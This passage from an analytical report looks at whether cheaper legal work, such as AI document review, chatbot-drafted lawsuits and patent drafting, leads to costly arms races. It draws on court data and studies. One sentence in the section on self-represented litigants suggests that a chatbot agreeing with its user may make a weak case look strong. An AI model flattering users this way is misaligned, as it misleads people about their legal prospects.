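ComplexDiscovery (2026) attributes the growth in spending to growth in the world's data, which it expects to rise from 181 zettabytes in 2025 to 812 in 2030 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). Spending is growing much more slowly, so each dollar would have to cover about 3.1 times as much data in 2030 as in 2025. But this ratio counts all the world's data, most of which nobody requests in a lawsuit. The assumed growth rate of 35 per cent a year is also at the upper end of published forecasts. Engstrom and Gelbach point out that much of the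 evidence in lawsuits consists of messages between people, who can write only a limited number. They cite a forecast that business email per user would grow by 3 per cent between 2015 and 2019.

### Large companies and the median case

Business groups often cite earlier figures from Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies* (2010). The survey went to the Fortune 200, the 200 largest American companies by revenue, and 37 answered at least part of it. Their average outside litigation costs rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Among the 20 companies with figures for every year, the average rose from $66 million to $140 million. The groups behind the survey were campaigning for narrower discovery.

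These totals cover all of a company's litigation, not just discovery. Curl and colleagues present them as averages for cases with over $250,000 in legal fees, but that threshold applies to a different part of the survey. The totals also end before predictive coding came into use, so at most they show what happened as digital files replaced paper.

The survey's breakdown by industry makes even that doubtful. In health care and insurance, litigation costs rose from 0.45 to 1.15 per cent of revenue, excluding two companies with unusually high costs. In all other industries, they rose only from 0.27 to 0.28 per cent. Companies of every kind switched to email in those years, so an arms race over digital documents should have raised costs more widely. The samples are small and changed from year to year, but most of the increase relative to revenue seems to have come from two industries with legal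 troubles of their own.

In ordinary cases, discovery usually costs little compared with what is at stake. Lee and Willging (2009), in *Federal Judicial Center National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey*, asked lawyers about federal civil cases that had closed in late 2008, and nearly half of those invited responded. The median case cost the plaintiff $15,000 and the defendant $20,000, including lawyers' fees. Discovery made up 20 per cent of the plaintiff's costs and 27 per cent of the defendant's, which was 1.6 and 3.3 per cent of the amount at stake. More than half of the lawyers thought discovery had cost about the right amount for the stakes.

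Electronic documents accounted for only a small part of discovery costs. Lawyers reported requests for them in only 30 to 40 per cent of the cases that had any discovery. In those cases, electronic documents made up 10 per cent of the median defendant's discovery costs. Multiplying medians is crude, but it suggests that free e-discovery would have saved such a defendant about 3 per cent of the cost of the lawsuit.

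Lawyers give much higher figures when asked for their general impressions of discovery costs. In a survey by the American Bar Association's Section of Litigation, members' median estimate was that discovery takes 70 per cent of the cost of cases that don't go to trial. Some of these lawyers may handle larger cases than average, but the gap is wide enough that estimates based on general impressions deserve little weight.

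Both surveys of actual costs could be right, because a few very large cases can account for much of the spending. In Lee and Willging's sample, costs at the 95th percentile were $280,000 for plaintiffs and $300,000 for defendants. Predictive coding has fixed costs, such as setting up and training the software, so it helps most in these large cases.

A repeat of the 2009 survey could have shown whether costs fell once predictive coding was in use. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019) was an attempt at one, but only 91 lawyers responded, too few to support any conclusions.

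### A limit that moves with the price

American judges can refuse a discovery request that is too expensive. Since 1983, the federal rules have required discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case, and a 2015 amendment moved this requirement into the definition of what a party may request. Judges must consider the amount in dispute, the importance of the issues, each side's resources and access to information, how much the documents would help, and whether the burden or expense "outweighs its likely benefit".

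A limit on effort lets the parties keep a saving, but this limit depends partly on cost. Suppose a judge thinks $50,000 is a reasonable amount to spend on review in a $1 million dispute. That covers 50,000 documents at $1 each, or 200,000 at 25 cents each. If the price falls to 25 cents and the judge allows all 200,000, the company still pays $50,000, and the absorbed share is 1. With a fixed limit of 50,000 documents, the company would pay $12,500 and save $37,500.

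The rule doesn't require judges to think this way, because they must also consider the likely benefit of reviewing more documents. The first 50,000 documents may come from the mailboxes of the people who negotiated the disputed contract, while the next 150,000 may not be worth reviewing even at 25 cents each. If the judge stops at 100,000 documents, review costs $25,000 and the absorbed share is one third.

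Engstrom and Gelbach expect total discovery costs to fall because they think review software will improve faster than the volume of documents grows, but they caution that judges may approve ever wider requests. Several studies have found the software at least as good as human reviewers at finding relevant documents, for a fraction of the cost, but those studies hold the size of the request fixed. In a 2013 case involving Chevron, a judge rejected a complaint about burdensome discovery and noted that predictive coding had made review much cheaper, though a single ruling doesn't show how often judges reason this way.

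The parties now also fight about the software itself. Some courts have required a side that uses predictive coding to disclose the documents it used to train the software, while others have only encouraged it to do so. Either way, the parties may need to pay technical experts as well as lawyers.

### How much of the growth comes from rivalry?

Spending on e-discovery can grow because there are more disputes, because companies keep more files, or because each side asks for and hands over more than it needs to. Only the last is an arms race. Companies adopted email and cloud storage to run their businesses, so even cooperative opponents would have had more to search. Without better software, spending might have been even higher.

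The most direct evidence of excessive discovery is the number of pages produced. In major cases that went to trial in 2008, companies in the Lawyers for Civil Justice survey reported that discovery produced an average of 4,980,441 pages, of which 4,772, or about one in a thousand, became trial exhibits. However, lawyers also use documents to question witnesses and decide whether to settle, and they can't know which pages matter until someone has looked. Lee and Willging found that the electronic documents went unused in about one case in five, and that more than 60 per cent of lawyers thought discovery had produced the right amount of information.

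Curl and colleagues, who see discovery as a warning about AI, acknowledge that the evidence is too limited for firm causal claims. A good test would compare similar cases before and after courts accepted predictive coding, measuring the number of documents requested, the price of reviewing each one and the final bill. Even the price is uncertain, since GW Law reports that studies of the cost per document or per gigabyte differ by a factor of ten to a hundred. The absorbed share for e-discovery is therefore unknown. The record shows that total spending can rise despite a large saving in hours per document, but not that competition between opponents used up the saving.

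### AI review in 2025 and 2026

Generative AI has made review cheaper again. It can judge documents from written instructions, so lawyers don't have to train it on thousands of examples. ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026) found that human review most often cost between 50 cents and $1 a document, while AI review commonly cost between 11 and 50 cents. These figures are the impressions of 53 respondents, nearly 40 per cent of whom didn't know the charge in their contracts for documents the AI failed to process.

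The price of reviewing one more document may fall much further. In October 2025, Relativity (2025), a large supplier of review software, announced that its standard subscription would include its AI review tools. LawSites' *Relativity Fest 2025* (2025) reported that customers had previously paid extra for them. The change was due to take effect in April 2026. A competitor, Everlaw, announced similar plans within weeks, and a technology director at the law firm Finnegan described the result as a price war.

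A company that pays a fee for every document has a reason to narrow the set before review begins. The law firm DWF's *A new era for eDiscovery* (2025) welcomed the end of the separate fee because such costs had traditionally shaped how clients planned their reviews. Customers still pay to store the documents, and lawyers still have to check what the AI flags. But a company will find it harder to argue to a judge that a wider request is too expensive when using the software on more documents adds no fee.

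Relativity (2026) says that customers have cut review time by up to 85 per cent and found up to 30 per cent more relevant documents than with manual review. Both figures are best cases reported by a company that sells the software. Finding more relevant documents could make settlements and verdicts more accurate, but it also gives both sides more to read and argue about.

There are no comparable figures yet for how many documents parties request in each case. ComplexDiscovery projects that worldwide spending on document review will rise from $12.16 billion in 2025 to $14.60 billion in 2030. If the average price per document halved over those years, 2.4 times as many documents would be reviewed, and reviewing the extra documents would cost about 1.4 times what the lower price would have saved on the original volume. Some of the extra documents would come from new disputes and ordinary data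 growth, so this estimate would overstate the effect of rivalry. A better test would be to compare the number of documents requested in similar cases before and after April 2026, when many of Relativity's customers stopped paying for AI review by the document.

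## What has generative AI done to the courts so far?

Federal courts record every lawsuit and nearly everything that happens in it, although nobody counts how many documents American litigants request from each other. Since chatbots became widely available, many more people have sued without a lawyer. Paperwork per case has also grown, even when both sides have lawyers. It is harder to tell whether anyone is getting better results for less money.

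### Three obstacles to cheaper outcomes

Regulation is the first of three obstacles that Curl and colleagues see to cheaper legal outcomes. American states allow only licensed lawyers to apply the law to a particular person's situation. Upsolve, a New York nonprofit, trained volunteers to help people with a tick-box form for answering debt collection suits. More than 70 per cent of defendants in such suits lose because they never respond. Upsolve won a court order protecting its work, but an appeals court threw the order out. Nobody yet knows whether the states' rules also cover chatbots.

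The adversarial system is the second obstacle, since opposing lawyers can cancel out each other's gains. Curl and colleagues add that lawyers who bill by the hour have little reason to stop this. They see a milder version in contracts. Between 1996 and 2016, American merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages as lawyers on each side tried to gain an advantage. The legal scholar John Coates argues that the extra pages address real new risks, while others point out that German contracts seem to work as well with fewer words. Contract lawyers can also improve a deal for both sides, which is rarer in a lawsuit.

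The third obstacle is that people still have to read what AI writes. A judge must understand a motion before ruling on it, and a company should understand a contract before signing it. Curl and colleagues cite a rough forecast by the law professor Yonathan Arbel that the volume of litigation will grow two- to fivefold. Arbel's *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (2025) warns that worse delivery of justice may cancel out the gains from wider access to it. Judges could take longer, delegate more to assistants or make it harder to sue.

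These arguments about what will happen by default rest mostly on analogies with earlier technology. Court records now provide a partial test of them.

### Who is suing without a lawyer?

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases filed since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For almost two decades, about 11 per cent of cases involved someone without a lawyer, known as a *pro se* litigant. The share was still 11.4 per cent in the 2023 fiscal year, then rose to 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

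Total filings were about 14 per cent above their earlier average, far short of Arbel's doubling. Self-represented cases made up 59 per cent of the growth. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, so most of the new self-represented litigants probably would not otherwise have hired one, although the totals would look the same if some clients had left their lawyers and others had replaced them.

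Nearly all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs. Their number roughly doubled, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. We would expect this if easier drafting encourages people to sue, since only plaintiffs choose whether to start a case.

Shah and Levy also grouped 86 types of case by how often people represented themselves before AI. The self-represented share rose sharply in the types where this was already common, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination. It barely moved in the others, such as patents and product liability, which tend to need expert witnesses and long procedural fights. All but six states also had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

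Vermont had the largest jump, from about 45 cases a year to 1,121 in 2024. Most of the new plaintiffs were immigrants asking a judge to order the immigration agency to decide their delayed applications. One widely shared Reddit post explained how to draft the papers with Microsoft Copilot, pay a lawyer $150 to check them, and file in Vermont. Each of these people had a real grievance, and their lawsuits benefit immigrants as a group if the agency responds by hiring staff and deciding more applications. But if it decides the same number and takes the people who sue first, the lawsuits only move some applicants ahead of others.

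### Did AI cause the increase?

To check whether people were using AI at all, Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. (A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit.) Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1 per cent of those from 2023, 3.5 per cent from 2024, 10.5 per cent from 2025 and 18 per cent from early 2026. The 18 per cent is not an estimate of how many self-represented people use AI, because the sample includes lawyers' complaints and comes from a public archive that has too few complaints from people representing themselves.

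Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the accuracy test Shah and Levy cite did not use legal text, and that AI detectors have wrongly flagged the work of non-native English speakers. The detector flagged almost none of the 800 older complaints, which are legal text, and this answers much of the first objection. It answers less of the second if more non-native speakers have started to sue.

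Even a perfect AI detector could not show whether the lawsuits would have happened without AI, and Shah and Levy do not claim that AI caused them. Everyone with an internet connection got access to chatbots at about the same time, so researchers can only compare these lawsuits with those from earlier years, not with those filed by a group that lacked access.

Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts suggests in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that rising consumer debt and defaults may be another cause. Self-represented filings also grew by nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. But the 2025 figure was 79 per cent above the earlier average, so economic hardship would need to have had a far larger effect this time to explain the whole increase.

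A second study, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), measures AI use differently, by writing style. It analyses about 2.8 million federal filings and the text of 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers in two broad categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint for even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so the study subtracts their share from the later one. The difference is 13.9 percentage points for complaints that people wrote freely, 4.3 for those on court forms and 9.8 overall.

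The share of complaints with visible AI writing, 9.8 per cent, is much smaller than the growth in filings. In Cohen-Sasson's data, self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after it, so about 35 per cent of the later cases were additional. Even if every complaint with visible AI writing was an additional case, these complaints would account for less than a third of the increase. The comparison is rough because the text comes from only two categories and the method misses people who used a chatbot for research or rewrote its draft. AI probably contributed to the increase, given the timing and the types of case involved, but we can't determine how much from either study.

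### More lawsuits, few wins

Shah and Levy found that the share of self-represented cases dismissed by a judge rose only from about 60 to 63 per cent. It should have risen much more if AI had mainly brought in hopeless cases. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 per cent, outright losses fell from 19 to 13 per cent, and outright wins stayed below 1 per cent. The figures cover only cases that ended within 180 days of filing, because many slower recent cases have not ended yet.

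Among freely written complaints in cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of those that Cohen-Sasson's method flagged and 53.6 per cent of the others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered. Their win rate was 6.4 per cent, against 8.4 per cent for the others, but these rates come from about 3 wins in 47 judgments and 28 in 333, which is too few to show a difference.

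The two studies are compatible. Only about one in six complaints in Cohen-Sasson's comparison was flagged, so a 7.5-point gap would raise the overall dismissal rate by little more than one point.

The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words compared with 4.4. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots are better at supplying citations than at stating the specific facts federal judges look for when deciding whether a claim is plausible. Easier drafting may also encourage people to file weaker cases, and a chatbot that agrees with its user may make a weak case look strong. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) adds that people without lawyers describe their problems differently than lawyers do, which tends to make language models perform poorly.

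None of this shows that using AI harms a particular litigant's chances. People who paste in a chatbot's text may have had weaker cases to begin with, and people who use chatbots more carefully may go undetected.

The new lawsuits can have value even if few of them succeed. If twice as many people sue and the win rate stays the same, twice as many win. In Shah and Levy's data, early settlements rose from roughly 390 to more than 900 a quarter, while early dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. That is roughly two and a half additional dismissals for each additional settlement.

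We would need to know what those settlements were for. Presumably some plaintiffs recovered money an employer or lender owed them, and some defendants paid to avoid a larger legal bill. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns businesses about baseless AI-written claims that increase the pressure to settle, but also tells them not to treat AI use as evidence that a claim lacks merit.

### People who could not afford a lawyer

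The arms-race argument applies better to two companies with large legal departments than to a tenant facing eviction. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (Colbert, 2026) cites a Legal Services Corporation estimate that 92 per cent of low-income Americans' substantial civil legal needs go unmet. Many of these people would have no legal help without a chatbot.

Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, but none would take his racial discrimination case against four universities that had rejected his son. According to Law360 Pulse, the Zhongs drafted their complaints with AI and have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen people without lawyers file "better pleadings" and more informed responses, but also cite cases that don't exist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro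 Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026).

Helping the weaker side can be worth doing even if it raises total costs. In the earlier $100,000 example, spending tripled once both sides had the tool, but the weaker side's chance of winning rose from 1 in 11 to 1 in 2, so the extra spending was not all waste.

Habitual litigants don't seem to account for most of the surge. Cohen-Sasson found that 79 per cent of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 per cent of the other complaints. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who got a fee waiver because they were poor fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent, and Cohen-Sasson concludes that the surge is not concentrated among the poorest. But the number of self-represented plaintiffs grew so much that the number of fee waivers must still have risen, by roughly 30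 per cent, so poor people also appear to be suing more, though the increase has been slower than among other people.

Workers who never go to court may also benefit, because an employer who knows that workers can sue has more reason to pay them correctly. Neither study measures this effect.

Abramowicz (2026) is hopeful that AI will make lawyers more productive and reduce legal costs. More cases could then go to a full trial if judges recognised how many of their procedures exist because lawyers are expensive.

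### Who pays for the extra paperwork?

A federal court keeps a log of each case, called a docket, with an entry for every motion, response, order and hearing. Shah and Levy matched 46 million entries to their cases. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158 per cent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Most of the increase came from the larger number of cases, but entries per case also rose by 38 per cent, from 16.9 to 23.3.

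Judges and their staff have so far handled the extra work without a visible delay, and about the same share of cases ends within 180 days as before. The records can't show whether judges and staff worked longer hours or gave each document less attention. Congress sets the number of federal judges and has added few since 1990.

Generative AI also costs opposing parties money, because a person using a chatbot can write another motion for almost nothing while the other side pays a lawyer to answer it. Colbert, who worked at a defence firm in Minneapolis, explains that lawyers have to respond to every claim, even one copied from a template, or risk giving up their client's objections to it. They must also check every citation.

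Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, quotes an employment lawyer who estimates that AI-assisted pro se cases cost 10 to 15 per cent more to defend than typical ones. Another lawyer received replies to court filings within an hour. These are impressions from lawyers who defend companies, and no one seems to have compared legal bills.

Courts can make litigants pay for abuse, but often less than the other side requests. In a dispute over internet domain names, a law firm asked for more than $210,000 for dealing with fake citations and repetitive motions, and the judge awarded about $66,000. The plaintiff appealed with a 456-page brief. In an Oklahoma case that Bloomberg Law describes, the defence asked for $7,000 and the judge imposed a $500 fine. Lawyers also misuse AI. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026)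 reports that three Florida appeal judges rebuked a family lawyer for using it to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments".

State courts hear more than 90 per cent of American civil cases, and their rules are generally simpler, so the effect there could be larger. Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of the 2026 civil lawsuits they studied in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). That figure excludes debt collection and doesn't show how many of the lawsuits would have been filed without AI. State judges already had little time to spare. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that panellists at a conference described judges handling more than 100 cases in a morning.

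The evidence from other countries is thinner. Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 cases brought by self-represented people in the 2025–26 fiscal year, up from 477 the year before, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). The court's figures don't link this 81 per cent rise to AI. In British Columbia, the appeal judge Susan Griffin warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, 2026). Some British lawyers have complained of long, hard-to-follow claims in employment tribunals, according to AI Directory's summary of a *Financial Times* article.

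### Have law firms' clients paid less?

There is little sign of lower prices. The median partner at a large American firm charged $1,050 an hour in 2024, 5.1 per cent more than in 2023, according to Curl and colleagues. But a client's bill also depends on the hours worked. If rates rise by 5 per cent and a case takes 20 per cent fewer hours, the client pays 16 per cent less.

There are no good figures for 2025 and 2026 on total legal bills for similar cases. *Why Legal Fees Aren't Going Down Despite AI Adoption*, a commentary that does not survey bills, asserts that AI has made lawyers more efficient but not cheaper. Some clients are finding ways to buy less legal work. Michael Ansell, who represents workers, told Bloomberg Law that many clients now want a lawyer only to review and revise documents, which Ansell suspects a chatbot wrote.

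Unchanged bills would not prove an arms race, because a firm that charges the same fee for half the work may keep the difference as profit. The client is then no better off, but the lawyers have time for something else, and competition between firms may eventually lower the fee.

Docket entries give some indication of whether lawyers are instead spending the saved time on more work for each case. In cases where both sides had lawyers, Shah and Levy found 23 per cent more entries in the first 180 days than before AI. Suppose the cost of a case is proportional to its entries and AI caused the whole increase. If AI halved the cost of each entry, the extra entries would use up 23 per cent of the possible saving. If AI cut that cost by only 19 per cent, they would use up all of it. The actual share could be outside this range, because the count treats a one-page notice the same as a 50-page motion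 and includes the court's own orders. To calculate it, researchers would need law firms' records of hours spent on similar cases before and after the firms adopted AI.

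## Do cheaper patent filings mean more invention?

A patent application, like a lawsuit, costs money to write and takes up a public official's time. Cheaper drafting should therefore bring in more applications, but not necessarily more inventions. Court rulings seem to have helped raise patent counts in the American chip industry in the 1980s and 1990s, and subsidies seem to have done the same later in China.

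### What patents are for

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or using an invention for up to 20 years. In exchange, the owner has to publish a description of it. The invention must be new, useful and not obvious. According to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the US Patent and Trademark Office received about 527,000 new applications in the 2024 fiscal year, granted about 365,000 patents and employed 8,944 examiners.

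An examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and then accepts or rejects each claim (a statement of what the patent would cover). The applicant can narrow the claims or argue back. Frakes and Wasserman report in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* that all this takes an examiner an average of 19 hours per application. Showing that an invention is obvious takes especially long, because the examiner may have to combine evidence from several documents. An examiner who cannot state a proper reason for refusal has to grant the patent.

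A drug company typically uses a patent to keep copies off the market while it recovers the cost of its research. The law intends this use, which gives companies a reason to invent. But a company can also use patents to threaten a rival's factory, or to deter a rival from suing by making a countersuit likely. For these purposes, its patents need to be strong compared with its rivals' patents, so patenting becomes a contest.

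### Stockpiling patents in the chip industry

In surveys from 1983 and 1994, research managers at American semiconductor companies ranked patents among the least effective ways to profit from an invention. They relied more on secrecy, manufacturing skill and getting to market first. Yet *The patent paradox revisited* (Hall and Ziedonis, 2001) reports that the industry's patents per million dollars of research spending doubled from about 0.3 in 1982 to 0.6 in 1992. The ratio barely changed in manufacturing as a whole and fell in pharmaceuticals.

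Hall and Ziedonis trace the increase to the courts. An appeals court for patent cases, created in 1982, turned out to favour patent owners. In 1986 Polaroid won almost $1 billion from Kodak, which also had to stop selling instant cameras. At about the same time, Texas Instruments successfully sued over its chip patents and raised the royalties it charged other companies. Chip makers feared being ordered to stop production, because by the mid-1990s a new factory cost over $1 billion and was out of date in little more than five years.

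In 1998 Hall and Ziedonis interviewed managers at seven companies. One company had gone from owning 30 patents in 1990 to filing over 300 applications in a single year. Another had increased its filings from around 100 in 1993 to over 650 in 1996 while its research budget stayed fairly stable. One manager explained that there had been "a lot of patentable inventions sitting around", but the company had not spent the time and money to patent them. Some negotiators just counted patents because they are so hard to value.

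The statistical part of the study covers 95 companies from 1979 to 1995. It leaves out large diversified companies such as IBM, Motorola and Toshiba. Among 34 companies that were publicly traded before 1984, those with 10 per cent more plant and equipment per employee obtained nearly 6 per cent more patents in 1989–93, other things being equal. There was no such link in 1979–83. Research spending per employee predicted patenting in 1979–83 but not in 1989–93. We would expect this pattern if companies were patenting to protect their factories.

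Cheaper drafting could lead companies to patent the inventions they have "sitting around." Suppose a patent on an old invention would be worth $5,000 to a company as a bargaining chip. If drafting the application costs $10,000 and the official fees are $2,000, the company won't file. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $1,000, the total falls to $3,000 and the company files. Its rivals do the same with their old inventions. Everyone then has more patents without having invented anything new, and because negotiators compare one company's collection with another's, the additions largely cancel out.

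Hall and Ziedonis leave open whether the race was wasteful overall, since large patent collections may also help companies trade technical knowledge. Kortum and Lerner had attributed the general rise in American patenting to more productive research. If chip companies were instead patenting more marginal inventions, the average patent should have become less important. Hall and Ziedonis found only weak evidence of this. Later patents had cited chip patents 1.5 times as often as they cited the average manufacturing patent, and this ratio fell to 1.4 during the 1980s. The number of claims per patent did not decline.

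### New companies that needed patents

Stronger patents also seem to have helped new companies enter the industry. These companies designed chips and paid others to make them. Because they had no factories, they had less to fear from an order to stop production, but they needed patents to attract investors and keep rivals out of their niche markets. Hall and Ziedonis estimate that design firms founded after 1982 were almost five times as likely to patent as the rest of the sample, after allowing for size and research spending.

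The number of design firms grew quickly after 1986. Patents can't explain all of that growth, because a standard manufacturing process and factories for hire also made it easier to start such a company. Design firms did only about 15 per cent of the sample's research even in the later years, so the large manufacturers account for most of the rise in patents per research dollar. Still, a new company with an original design and little money for lawyers may gain far more from cheap drafting than a manufacturer that files hundreds of applications a year.

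### Examiners with less time

Strict examiners could limit a patent race. If the patent office refused everything obvious, companies would run out of things to patent and could keep more of what they save from cheaper drafting. But most of the managers Hall and Ziedonis interviewed thought the standard had fallen too low.

One likely reason is that examiners lack time. American patent examiners get fewer hours per application each time they move up a pay grade, and Frakes and Wasserman used this rule to measure the effect of time. Their study followed about 9,000 examiners and more than a million applications that the office finished with between 2002 and 2012. It compared the same examiners before and after promotion, so differences between strict and lenient examiners don't distort the result. Supervisors also assign applications largely at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners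 shouldn't be getting better inventions to review.

The table gives the hours for applications about artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. The grant rates cover all fields and are percentage-point increases since grade 7.

| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Increase in grant rate | Increase after allowing for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
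| 11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| 13, with partial authority to sign | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| 14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Halving examiners' time is associated with a rise of 10 to 19 percentage points in the grant rate, which averages 68 per cent. The last two promotions also reduce supervision, which could explain part of the change, but grant rates rose with the earlier promotions too. Examiners with less time searched less and raised fewer objections that an invention was obvious. The patents they granted were also less likely to succeed in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. Many of the additional patents were therefore probably mistakes, though some may have been good inventions that a more thorough examiner would have wrongly refused.

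Frakes and Wasserman also argue that doubling examiners' time would cut the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). This is less certain than the effect of a promotion, because a senior examiner given twice as long might not go back to a junior examiner's habits. The extra time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in application and litigation costs, according to a summary of Frakes and Wasserman's *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019) on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship.

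Fees make the problem worse. Wasserman told a Senate committee that examination fees covered less than half the cost of examination. The patent office made up the difference with fees it collects only if it grants a patent, which gives it a financial reason to grant patents when money is short. In a Hamilton Project proposal, Frakes and Wasserman recommended changing the fees, limiting repeat applications for the same invention and giving examiners more time. Higher application fees would also discourage weak filings, but they would be hardest on inventors with little money.

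### What patent lawsuits cost

A wrongly granted patent does most of its damage when the owner uses it against someone. In *The Private Costs of Patent Litigation*, Bessen and Meurer (2006) used share prices to estimate the cost of being sued. They compared each company's share price around the start of a lawsuit with the price predicted from the rest of the market, and treated the difference as the cost investors expected. The main sample had 2,648 lawsuits from 1984 to 1999.

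Companies that faced a lawsuit lost about half a per cent of their market value. The average loss was $28.7 million in 1992 dollars and the median was $2.9 million, while legal fees averaged only about half a million. Lawsuits also distract managers and scare off customers. When Intel sued Cyrix, a start-up that made compatible processors, computer manufacturers hesitated to buy from Cyrix for a year and a half. Cyrix lost much of its lead even though it won the case.

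In the cases where both sides were publicly traded, the sued company's shares fell, and the patent owner's shares fell slightly too. If share prices are a good guide, these lawsuits destroyed wealth or passed it to outsiders such as rivals and consumers. In a later version, Bessen and Meurer (2008) put the expected cost to companies accused of infringement at over $16 billion a year by the late 1990s. Bessen and Meurer's *The Costs and Benefits of Patents to Innovators* concludes that the patent system discourages innovation by the average publicly traded American company but encourages it in some industries, such as pharmaceuticals.

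Glynn Lunney, a law professor broadly sympathetic to their reforms, thinks the share-price method is fatally flawed. Lunney's *On the Continuing Misuse of Event Studies* argues that news of a lawsuit often lowers share prices by ten times as much as any reasonable estimate of lost profits would justify. Dividing the average loss by ten would leave about $2.9 million, still nearly six times the legal fees, but the corrected figures might no longer show that patents cost these companies more than they bring in. A Cato Institute article adds that prices may recover after the period the researchers measured.

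Later results are mixed. Bessen, Neuhäusler and colleagues' *Trends in private patent costs and rents for publicly-traded United States firms* (2018) again found that patent costs exceeded benefits in 1999–2000, and exceeded forecast benefits for 2005–09. Giudici and Blount's *Market Reactions to NPE Litigation* (2017) examined lawsuits by large companies that own patents but make no products, often called patent trolls. It found little or no market reaction, according to the law blog Written Description (2017). An earlier post on the blog, Written Description (2013), points out that comparing companies' own costs and benefits would not show whether patents make society better off.

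### When China paid people to file

China made patents cheaper by subsidising them. *Patent statistics a good indicator for innovation in China* distinguishes subsidies for filing fees, subsidies for examination fees and rewards for granted patents. Filing subsidies help even an applicant whose invention is worthless. Rewards for granted patents are harder to abuse, but they still encourage applicants to split one invention across several applications or narrow their claims until an examiner has no reason to refuse them.

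IIPLA's *China Moves to Eliminate Patent Subsidies Amid Shift Toward Quality Over Quantity* reports that China's patent subsidies helped to create a patent system almost from nothing after 1985, but that many applicants filed to profit from the payments rather than to protect real inventions. The government announced that it would phase out all patent subsidies by 2025 to shift the focus from quantity to quality, according to Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022). In January 2024 it also tightened the rules for utility models, a simpler type of patent that accounted for most low-quality patents, according to *Transnational Ramifications of Elevating the Inventiveness Threshold for Chinese Utility Model Patents*.

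China granted 394,462 invention patents in the first half of 2025, down 29 per cent from 553,649 a year earlier. Chinese companies probably did not become that much less inventive in a year. Grants of utility models fell by 22 per cent. The law firm SLW, which reports these figures in *Chinese Invention Patent Grants Down Almost 29% in First Half of 2025* (2025), says the Chinese patent office gave no reason for the drop in invention patents. SLW suggests the end of subsidies, a crackdown on "abnormal" applications and a new target for high-value patents as possible causes. Design patents rose by 3 per cent even though the government had planned to end all patent subsidies, so the end of subsidies is probably not the whole explanation.

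Filings abroad fell too. Managing IP's *Data* reports that Chinese companies filed fewer applications at the major patent offices after the government cancelled the subsidies, and local lawyers expected the drop to continue for years. This suggests that the subsidies had also added to the work of examiners in other countries. Some incentives to file remained. SLW's *China to Cancel All Patent Subsidies* mentions lower corporate taxes, eligibility for a stock exchange listing and, reportedly, shorter prison sentences.

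China's experience is only a partial guide to what AI will do. A subsidy can make it profitable to file a worthless application, while free drafting only removes a cost, so applicants would still need a reason to want the patent. They would also still have to pay the official fees, which become a larger share of their costs and a more important restraint on weak applications as drafting gets cheaper.

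### AI and patent offices in 2025 and 2026

There is no clear evidence yet that AI has caused a surge in patent applications. *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (Brachmann, 2026) reports that patents about generative AI have tripled in two years, but those patents may have been drafted without AI.

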